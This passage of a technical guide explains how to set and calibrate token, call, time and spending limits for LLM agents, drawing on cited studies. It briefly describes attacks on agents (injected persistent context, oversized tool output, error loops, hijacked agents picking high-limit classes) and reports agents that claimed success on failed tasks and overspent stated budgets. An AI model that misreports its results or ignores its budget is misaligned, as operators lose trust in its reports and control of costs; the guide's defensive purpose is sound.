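A person who can extend the limit needs to know what the agent has used, what it has finished and how much more it is requesting. The software should save the conversation, the running totals, any idempotency keys and a list of actions with unknown outcomes. Otherwise, the agent may repeat work or payments when it resumes. An extension should raise the limit without resetting the running total, as Dakota now does when an operator changes a payment limit.

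Automatic top-ups extend a spending limit without anyone's approval. Many services sell prepaid credit and can charge a customer's card whenever the balance falls below a chosen level. Prepaid credit alone caps spending, because the agent has to stop when the money runs out, but with automatic top-up the balance only determines when the next charge occurs. The chief executive of Maxio, a billing-software company, reportedly ran up a $1,000 bill this way over one weekend. If each top-up were $50, the card would show twenty ordinary-looking charges.

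If the starting balance is *b*, each top-up is *a* and the service makes *k* top-ups, the agent can spend

*b* + *ka*

The agent's spending has no upper limit unless something limits *k*, the number of top-ups. With a starting balance of $50 and a maximum of two $50 top-ups a month, the agent could spend at most $150 in the first month. An email after each top-up would alert someone to the spending but wouldn't limit it.

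### A recovery pool that never refills

Retries can renew a budget in the same way. If a request has a budget of 180,000 tokens and the software gives it a fresh budget after every failure, it can use 720,000 tokens with three retries and an unlimited number with unlimited retries. An attacker could exploit the limit by causing failures on purpose, since each failure would give the agent more tokens. Chen and colleagues give this as their reason for keeping recovery separate from the ordinary budget.

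At the start of a request, the Bounded Autonomy system sets aside 10% of the total token budget, or 20,000 tokens out of 200,000, for recovering interrupted subtasks. All interrupted subtasks share this pool, and a request can make at most three recovery attempts in total, whether or not they succeed. Nothing refills the pool or extends the deadline.

An attempt can begin after a subtask exhausts its budget, after the gateway detects a loop or similar anomaly, or after a temporary fault such as a timeout. The process then has four steps:

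1. The Host stops ordinary work and settles the cost of any calls in progress.
2. It checks which actions took effect, using the three rules above.
3. It builds a new context from verified facts and confirmed results, leaving out any content that the gateway has withheld.
4. The agent resumes the interrupted subtask, with the pool paying for every model call. The Host checks the outcome before it lets later subtasks start.

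Recovery ends when the pool can't cover the next call, even if some tokens remain, so a small pool can be useless. In the experiments, Qwen's maximum reply was 16,000 tokens, which the gateway had to reserve before each call. A pool of 20,000 tokens would leave only about 4,000 for input.

Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-Flash with and without recovery under their three simulated attacks, combining results from all four intensity levels. Both versions kept the token limits, so the results without recovery show what happens when the software simply stops an interrupted subtask.

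| Attack | Task success with recovery | Task success without recovery | Interrupted subtasks recovered | Share of the pool used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent context | 58% | 21% | 77% | 39% |
| Oversized tool output | 64% | 23% | 81% | 19% |
| Error loops | 55% | 31% | 59% | 32% |

Hard stops can make an agent abandon many tasks that it could have finished. Under the strongest persistent-context attack, an agent with no token limits still completed 57% of its tasks. Limits without recovery protected the budget but reduced success to 21% across all levels of that attack, including the mildest. Recovery prevented much of this loss while using an average of only 2% to 4% of the total token budget.

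The comparison doesn't show which part of recovery caused the improvement. The extra tokens may have helped, and the new context may have helped by leaving out text that the attacker inserted. If the new context accounts for most of the gain, giving an agent more tokens without cleaning up its context would help much less. The results also come from a single model on customer-service tasks whose outcomes the Host could verify in a database.

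### Telling the model its remaining budget

An agent that is told how much of its budget remains could plan around the limit instead of running into it. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Budget Tracker, a short text that the software adds after every tool result. The text lists how many searches and page visits the agent has used and how many remain. The agent also gets brief advice at the start on how to behave when the budget is high or low.

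The researchers compared agents with and without the tracker on three sets of research questions. Both versions could make up to 100 searches and visit up to 100 pages, and the software stopped them when they reached either limit. The tracker improved accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points in all nine combinations of model and question set. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on BrowseComp, for instance, rose from 12.6% to 14.6%. The scores are averages of three runs, and some of the gains are close to the variation between runs.

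A second comparison on BrowseComp shows where the benefit came from:

| Agent | Limit for each tool | Accuracy | Average searches | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.87 | 5.2 cents |
| With tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.48 | 6.8 cents |
| Without tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.24 | 9.9 cents |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that the agent with the tracker matched the accuracy of the 100-call agent at 31% lower cost. Under the same limit of ten calls, however, it cost 31% more than the agent without the tracker, because it searched more and read more pages when the tracker showed that calls remained. The cost per correct answer was about 53 cents with the tracker and 50 cents without it. The tracker therefore helped the agent make better use of its allowance but didn't reduce spending under a given limit.

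The W&D agent has a similar countdown, which shows the model before each turn how many steps remain. Lin, Liew and colleagues didn't compare the agent with a version without one, so their results don't show whether the countdown helped.

All these agents had a hard stop. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, examined what models do without one. They gave each model 500 questions and a total budget of $10,000 for web searches, and varied the price of a search. At $25 per search, the budget covered 400 searches. The prompt stated the budget and the current cost, but the model could keep searching after the money ran out.

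Most of the six open models searched less as the price rose, but they systematically exceeded the budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed closest to it. Gemma 3 27B and another version of Qwen3 often overspent even at prices above $50, when the budget covered fewer than 200 searches. With a less explicit prompt, none of the six kept its searches under control. The overspending results cover only the open models, although Wu and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 in other parts of the study. A stronger model might follow the budget more closely. The budget covered many separate questions, so the test resembles an account ceiling more than a limit on one long request.

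The models also chose badly which questions to spend money on, since the searches that fitted the budget matched poorly with the questions that would have benefited most. A small classifier that reads a model's internal state often chose better, though the cap still had to be set from outside the model. With searches allowed for 40% of the questions in one set, the classifier raised Gemma's score from 0.67 to 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.72 with or without it.

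### Stopping before the limit

An agent that could recognise a hopeless task might stop well before its budget ran out. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, on box-pushing puzzles, web research, software repairs and managing a simulated warehouse. Each model first worked without a budget while the researchers recorded its actions. They then replayed the recording up to each turn and asked the same model either to estimate a range for how much more it would need or to declare the task impossible.

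In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted that the task was feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their predictions changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run. A manager deciding whether to extend a budget should therefore be wary of an agent's prediction that it is nearly done.

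Even these late warnings had some value. The researchers calculated what would have happened if the software had stopped each run the first time the model declared the task impossible:

| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64% | 124 of 215 | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 123 of 221 | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 101 of 183 | 3.3% |
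| Qwen3 235B | 39% | 140 of 306 | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 62 of 169 | 2.2% |

The last column gives the share of predictions during successful runs in which the model wrongly called the task impossible. Stopping on these predictions would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Savings were largest on the warehouse and software tasks and close to zero on web research, where most runs ended before the model called the task impossible.

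Every model left many of its failed runs without a warning. Opus, for example, gave none in 107 of 169, so an operator who relied on it would still need a limit for those runs. The savings were also calculated from replayed recordings. In live use, asking for an estimate after every turn would consume tokens, which were deliberately left out of the calculation.

Training raised a small Qwen model's accuracy at the simpler judgement, predicting whether it could finish a puzzle, from 25.5% to about 90%. Even after further training, its estimated ranges for the resources it still needed contained the true amount only 47% of the time. Similarly trained models kept only 17% to 36% of their score when tested on a different kind of task.

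Ordinary code can sometimes forecast costs just as well. In the warehouse simulation, Lin, Wang and colleagues compared the models with a formula that assumes spending will continue at its average rate. If an agent has spent *C* after *k* of *T* turns, the forecast for the remaining cost is

(*C*/*k*) × *T* − *C*

A simple formula assumes that an agent will keep spending at the same average rate per turn, so one that has spent $60,000 after four of twelve turns would need another $120,000. The formula often predicted total cost about as well as the models did, although the models were usually better at predicting their use of storage space. It uses no tokens, and the software can use it to start steering the agent before it gets close to its limit. The formula works only if the number of turns is known in advance, as it was in the warehouse task but rarely is in research or programming.

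## Choosing the limits

A limit that is too low stops requests that would have succeeded, and the operator still pays for the unfinished work, while one that is too high lets each runaway request use more resources before it stops. An operator can estimate both losses and choose a limit that keeps their total low.

### False stops and runaway requests

Consider an invented agent whose median request costs $0.40. Most of its requests are cheap and a few are very expensive. A simple model for such costs is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve. The curve's standard deviation, σ, is 1 in this example. The cost that lies *z* standard deviations above the middle of the curve is

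*C* = $0.40 × *e*^(σ*z*)

The 99th percentile lies at *z* = 2.33, so 99% of requests cost less than about $4.10.

A ceiling of $4.10 limits each runaway to that amount. It also causes 100 false stops in every 10,000 legitimate requests, a false stop being a normal request that the limit cuts short. If sorting out each false stop takes $5 of somebody's time, the total loss from *F* false stops and *k* runaways is

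*L* = *F*(*C* + $5) + *kC*

| Percentile | Ceiling, and loss per runaway | False stops per 10,000 requests | Total loss with 10 runaways | Total loss with 100 runaways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | $2.07 | 500 | $3,557 | $3,743 |
| 99th | $4.10 | 100 | $951 | $1,319 |
| 99.9th | $8.79 | 10 | $226 | $1,017 |
| 99.99th | $16.49 | 1 | $186 | $1,670 |

The strictest ceiling is the worst choice in both cases because it stops far more ordinary requests than runaways. The best choice depends on how common runaways are. The formula leaves out damage other than spending. The accounting agent in Mandiant's case study disrupted live transactions, and an operator who faces that risk has reason to choose a lower ceiling.

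Real costs can be more spread out than in this example, where the 99th percentile is about ten times the median. In the coding logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, the 99th percentile was $9.33, or 28 times the median of $0.33. A ceiling of ten times the median, $3.30, would have stopped between 1% and 10% of those requests. Operators should therefore base their limits on percentiles from their own records.

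### What a higher limit buys

Some of the requests a ceiling stops would have failed anyway, so the table overstates the harm from false stops. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a comparison of ways to connect agents to tools, the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, compared with 81,510 for the median completed run. The gap between failed and successful runs depends on what the limit measures. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) found that failed runs lasted 4.07 times as long as successful ones but cost only 1.27 times as much. For that work, a deadline would pick out failing runs much better than a cost ceiling.

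A run that reaches its limit may still have succeeded. In *CURA* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, a weak agent reached its 100-step cap in 147 runs, and 15 of those were scored as correct. The software should check the agent's output before discarding it.

The benefit of a higher limit depends on the task. On the data-science tasks in *DSAgentBench* (2026), raising the limit from 15 steps to 50 increased the success rate only from 24.54% to 25.81%. In the W&D tests on web research, raising the limit from 10 turns to 100 increased the number of correct answers from 44 to 66.

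A higher limit only wastes steps if the agent has met an obstacle it can't remove. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gave coding agents obstacles such as read-only file systems. A third of the runs used all 80 permitted steps, although the agents had already seen enough evidence to stop. The four models that did this most often continued for a median of 66 to 74 steps after seeing that evidence.

An operator can estimate the effect of a lower limit without rerunning every task. *OfficeTown* (2026) ran 406 tasks with a limit of 48 turns, then estimated the score at a lower limit by counting only the runs that had ended within it. This assumes that agents would behave the same way under the lower limit, but they may not if they know about it.

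### Calibrating a limit from past requests

Chen and colleagues set the token allowances in Bounded Autonomy from past runs that involved no attack and that the Host had verified as complete. The simplest version of their method works for a request ceiling too:

1. Collect the costs of *n* completed, legitimate requests and sort them from lowest to highest.
2. Choose α, the share of false stops to accept.
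3. Take the cost at position ℓ = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. Add a small margin.

With 99 requests and α = 0.05, the position is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the ceiling is the 95th-lowest cost. With ten requests, 11 × 0.95 = 10.45 rounds up to 11, but there are only ten costs. The smallest workable sample is 19 requests for α = 0.05, 99 for α = 0.01 and 999 for α = 0.001.

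The formula uses *n* + 1 because a new request of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking. With 99 past requests, five of the 100 places lie above the 95th value, so the chance of a false stop is 5%. This 5% is an average over all the samples the operator might have drawn. For a single sample of 99, the true rate is usually between about 2% and 9%.

Chen and colleagues apply the formula to token demand above a baseline. They calculate how far each task exceeded a baseline fitted to other tasks and take the excess at position ℓ. They then add that excess to a baseline fitted to all the tasks, and add 2%. They caution that this gives no finite-sample guarantee, so even an average of 5% isn't certain.

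Small samples also make the result fragile. Chen and colleagues had 23 training tasks for airline customer service. With α = 0.05, the formula picks the highest of the 23 scores, so one odd task could determine every airline allowance. Their smallest area had three training tasks, which is too few under their own rule, but they still report results for it.

If the software reserves the cost of calls in advance, the operator should sort requests by the credit each one needed, which is higher than its final bill. The operator also shouldn't count a request as complete just because the agent claims to have finished. In the main *CURA* system, 64 of 71 failures ended with the agent claiming success.

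### Records that an earlier limit has cut short

If an agent already has a limit, its records understate what requests need. Suppose the operator of the invented agent resets the limit each month to the 95th percentile of cost, using only requests that finished. The first limit is $2.07. It stops the most expensive 5% of requests, which are then missing from the next month's records, so the second limit is $1.46 and the third is $1.16. The third limit stops 14% of legitimate requests, though the operator expects it to stop 5%.

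Recording each stopped request at $2.07 doesn't solve the problem, because the request might have needed $3 or $10. Chen and colleagues treat the cost of an interrupted run as unknown or as a minimum. When they calibrate, they give incomplete tasks an infinite score. With 99 tasks and α = 0.05, five incomplete tasks are enough to make the 95th-lowest score infinite, and the method then produces no number.

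A practical remedy is to give a random 2% of requests a much higher ceiling, such as $20, and calibrate the limit using only those requests. Out of 10,000 requests, that yields 200 with almost complete costs. The choice has to be random, because a sample picked by employees would reflect their preferences.

### Setting the request and session ceilings together

A session can include (*S* − *U*)/*R* runaway requests, rounded down, without exceeding its ceiling, where *S* is the session ceiling, *R* is the request ceiling, and *U* is the total cost of the session's normal requests. The invented agent's requests cost 66 cents on average, more than the median because of the long tail, so ten of them cost $6.60. With *S* = $20 and *R* = $4.10, that leaves room for three runaways.

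An operator needs separate records of session cost, because multiplying request cost by requests per session at a given percentile gives the wrong answer. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, the 99th percentiles were 137 requests per session and $9.33 per request, which multiply to $1,278, but the 99th percentile of session cost was $178. That is 19 times the 99th percentile of request cost, while the ratio at the 90th percentile was 5.5. An operator who sets both ceilings at the 99th percentile therefore accepts a possible loss of $178 per session. A lower session ceiling would reduce that loss, and users could ask for a higher one in the few long sessions.

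Five stuck requests running in parallel could use up the session's $20 before anyone sees a result. The software could set aside the full $4.10 whenever a request starts, which would limit the session to four requests at once. But most requests cost far less, so users would often wait unnecessarily. Allowing only two requests at once is simpler and limits the amount at risk at any moment to $8.20.

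An attacker who knows the request ceiling can stay just below it. Five $4 requests use up the session budget without any of them reaching the $4.10 request ceiling. The session ceiling limits the loss, but it also locks out the user, which may be what the attacker wanted. Raising the session ceiling relative to the request ceiling delays the lockout but increases the possible loss. It is better to let the user open a new session without the old context, which removes any poisoned document, and to limit the number of new sessions with a daily ceiling. AWS also recommends slowing agents down as a daily budget runs low.

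The software can also check for several resource-heavy requests in a row. If requests were independent, three in a row would all exceed the 95th percentile of resource use only once in 8,000 times. But a hard project often produces several legitimate heavy requests close together, so the software should respond to a run by asking the user instead of ending the session.

### One limit or a limit for each kind of task

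A single limit is a poor fit for an agent that does several kinds of work. In *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Gharzeddine and Saab (2026) tested four agent designs on crafting puzzles of three depths, household tasks in a simulated home and financial research, with separate limits for each.

| Task | Limit on tool calls | Average tool calls in successful runs, by design |
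|---|---|---|
| Crafting, depth 2 | 30 | 7.4 to 11.9 |
| Crafting, depth 3 | 50 | 16.0 to 26.3 |
| Crafting, depth 4 | 100 | 23.4 to 69.1 |
| Household tasks | 75 | 12.9 to 34.7 |
| Financial research | 20 | 3.0 to 6.0 |

A limit of 30 calls for everything would stop most of the successful runs at depth 4 in three of the four designs, while a limit of 100 would let a stuck financial agent make 100 calls on a job that successful runs finished in about six or fewer. The right limit also depends on the agent's design, since the simplest agent solved its depth-4 puzzles in about a third of the calls that the others needed.

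A global limit can also concentrate false stops on one kind of work. For example, a workload might have 9,000 quick lookups with a median cost of $0.20 and 1,000 research jobs with a median cost of $2, both with σ = 1. A global limit of $7.25 stops about 100 requests, or 1% of the total, but 99 of them are research jobs, so about one research job in ten fails. Separate limits of $2.05 for lookups and $20.48 for research jobs also stop about 100 requests, but only 1% of each kind. A runaway lookup then costs $2.05 instead of $7.25.

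Assigning a request to a class before it runs is difficult. Bai and colleagues compared experts' estimates of how long software repairs would take people with the number of tokens agents used, and found a correlation of only 0.32. About 7% of the jobs rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average job rated over an hour. The models also predicted their own token use poorly, with correlations of at most 0.39, and consistently tended to guess too low.

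Classes work best when they depend on facts the software can check, such as which tools the request may use. The agent shouldn't choose its own class, because a hijacked agent would choose the one with the highest limit.

### Extensions and approval fatigue

An operator can start with a low limit and extend it for requests that need more. Gao and Peng tested this in *More with Less* (2025) on 100 software-repair tasks with three models from that year. They recorded how many turns the agents took without a limit, then set limits at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of those counts and told the agents how many turns remained.

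The limit at the 75th percentile cut costs by 24% to 68% with little effect on the number of tasks solved, even though it would have cut off about a quarter of the original runs. The reminders probably made agents finish sooner, and some of the long runs were failing anyway. Starting lower and granting a single extension saved another 12% to 24%. At the 25th percentile, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance collapsed, so the right percentile may depend on the model.

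Reminding an agent how much it has used may matter as much as the limit itself. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) limited one of its agents to 120 commands and $5 per instruction. It added a running count of commands because agents without one tended to spend the whole budget exploring and submit nothing.

An automatic extension also benefits runaways, so the software should first check for progress, such as a new verified result. Suppose that the invented agent starts with $2.07 and can get an extension to $8.79, and that, of the requests that reach the check, it turns away 80% of runaways and 5% of legitimate ones. The average runaway then costs $3.42, and about 35 legitimate requests in 10,000 stop early. A single ceiling of $4.10 would make the average runaway cost more and stop more legitimate requests. The advantage depends on the check's accuracy,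 which an operator would have to measure.

A person can make the decision instead, but people tire of being asked. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar permission prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that 80 involved users who had turned on automatic approval. Both studies concern permission to act, but there is little reason to expect people to be more careful with budgets.

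People will probably pay more attention to each prompt if they see fewer of them. The table below assumes an employee who sends 20 requests a day for five working days, and ten runaways for every 10,000 legitimate requests.

| Spending that triggers a prompt | How often the employee sees one | Share of prompts that involve a runaway |
|---|---|---|
| $2.07 | about once a day | 2% |
| $4.10 | about once a week | 9% |
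| $8.79 | about once every five weeks | 50% |

If 98 of every 100 approval prompts are harmless, users can easily get into the habit of approving them all. For large jobs, the operator can ask for approval at the start instead. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems in which the user approves a plan rather than each step. The plan could include a budget, such as $12 to compare five suppliers.

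### Revising the limits

A spending limit set in dollars becomes looser as prices fall. In 2025, Gao and Peng listed Claude 4 Opus at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. Anthropic now charges $4 and $20 for Opus 5.5, so the same limit allows 3.75 times as many tokens.

A cheaper model may need higher limits on calls and time. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks*, GPT-5-nano had the lowest price per token but averaged 78 calls and 144 minutes per task, compared with 56 calls and 47 minutes for DeepSeek-V3.2.

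Limits become too tight when users give agents longer jobs. If the invented agent's median cost doubles to $0.80 and the ceiling stays at $4.10, false stops rise from 100 to about 510 per 10,000 requests. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, which run to June 2026, the average coding request took 4.3 minutes, but one in a hundred took at least 43.9. The 35-minute deadline that Chen and colleagues used for customer service would have stopped more than 1% of those requests.

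AWS recommends a cost review before an operator deploys a new model or an expensive new tool, which is also a good time to recalibrate the limits. Between reviews, the operator can track the rate of false stops and the cost per successful task, as Oracle suggests. If the operator expects 1% of requests to reach a ceiling and 3% do, reading a sample of those requests will show whether the agent has started looping or its work has changed.

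### A worked configuration

The following limits are for an invented agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and finds and orders office supplies. Its running costs are the same as in the earlier example. The operator has records of 5,000 completed requests that ran under loose limits. On average, a request made 20 calls, used one sub-agent and took three minutes. The busiest 1% of sessions contained 20 or more requests.

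| Quantity | Request | Session | How the session figure is worked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and tool calls | 100 | 600 | 20 × 20 + 2 × 100 |
| Delegation depth | 1 level | 1 level | depth doesn't add up across requests |
| Sub-agents started | 3 | 26 | 20 × 1 + 2 × 3 |
| Duration | 20 minutes | 100 minutes of running time | 20 × 3 + 2 × 20 |
| Running cost | $4.50 | $23 | 20 × $0.66 + 2 × $4.50, rounded up |
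| Transaction value | $300 | $500 | company spending policy |

The operator bases the running-cost ceiling on the 99th percentile, $4.10. The agent's largest call has 60,000 tokens of context and a maximum reply of 4,000, so the software reserves 19 cents for it. Adding that and a 2% margin gives $4.38, which the operator rounds up to $4.50. An employee who reaches the ceiling can approve one extension of $4.50, which still counts toward the session.

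The limits on calls and duration are meant to catch loops and stalls that cost little, so they can be looser. In the records, 99.9% of requests used no more than 90 calls and 18 minutes, so the operator rounds up and sets the limits at 100 calls and 20 minutes. All the agents working on a request share both limits, and the clock pauses while the whole request waits for an approval. When a request reaches either limit, the agent returns what it has found.

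Setting every limit at the 99th percentile would have caused more false stops than the operator intended, because different requests can reach different limits. When 1% of requests reach the running-cost limit, 1% reach the purchase limit, and 0.1% reach each of the limits on calls and duration, between 1% and 2.2% of requests will reach at least one limit.

The agent compares up to three suppliers and can give each one to a sub-agent. Those sub-agents don't need to delegate further, so one level of delegation is enough. A job the agent schedules for later keeps its place in the hierarchy, so it can't gain an extra level.

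Most session limits allow for 20 average requests and two runaway ones. A session also ends after eight hours, so nobody can resume an abandoned one overnight.

The purchase limits follow a different rule, because a wrong order costs far more than a wasted model call. In the records, 99% of requests came to less than $280, including delivery, which supports a per-request ceiling of $300. The $500 session ceiling matches what the company lets an employee spend in a day without a manager's signature. It leaves $200 after a bad request that uses the full $300. The ceiling covers all of an employee's sessions that day combined, so opening a new session doesn't renew it.

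If the software reserves every cost in advance, a hijacked session can cost the operator at most $523, of which $500 is purchases. An operator who finds that too much should lower the purchase ceiling first, because running costs account for only $23.
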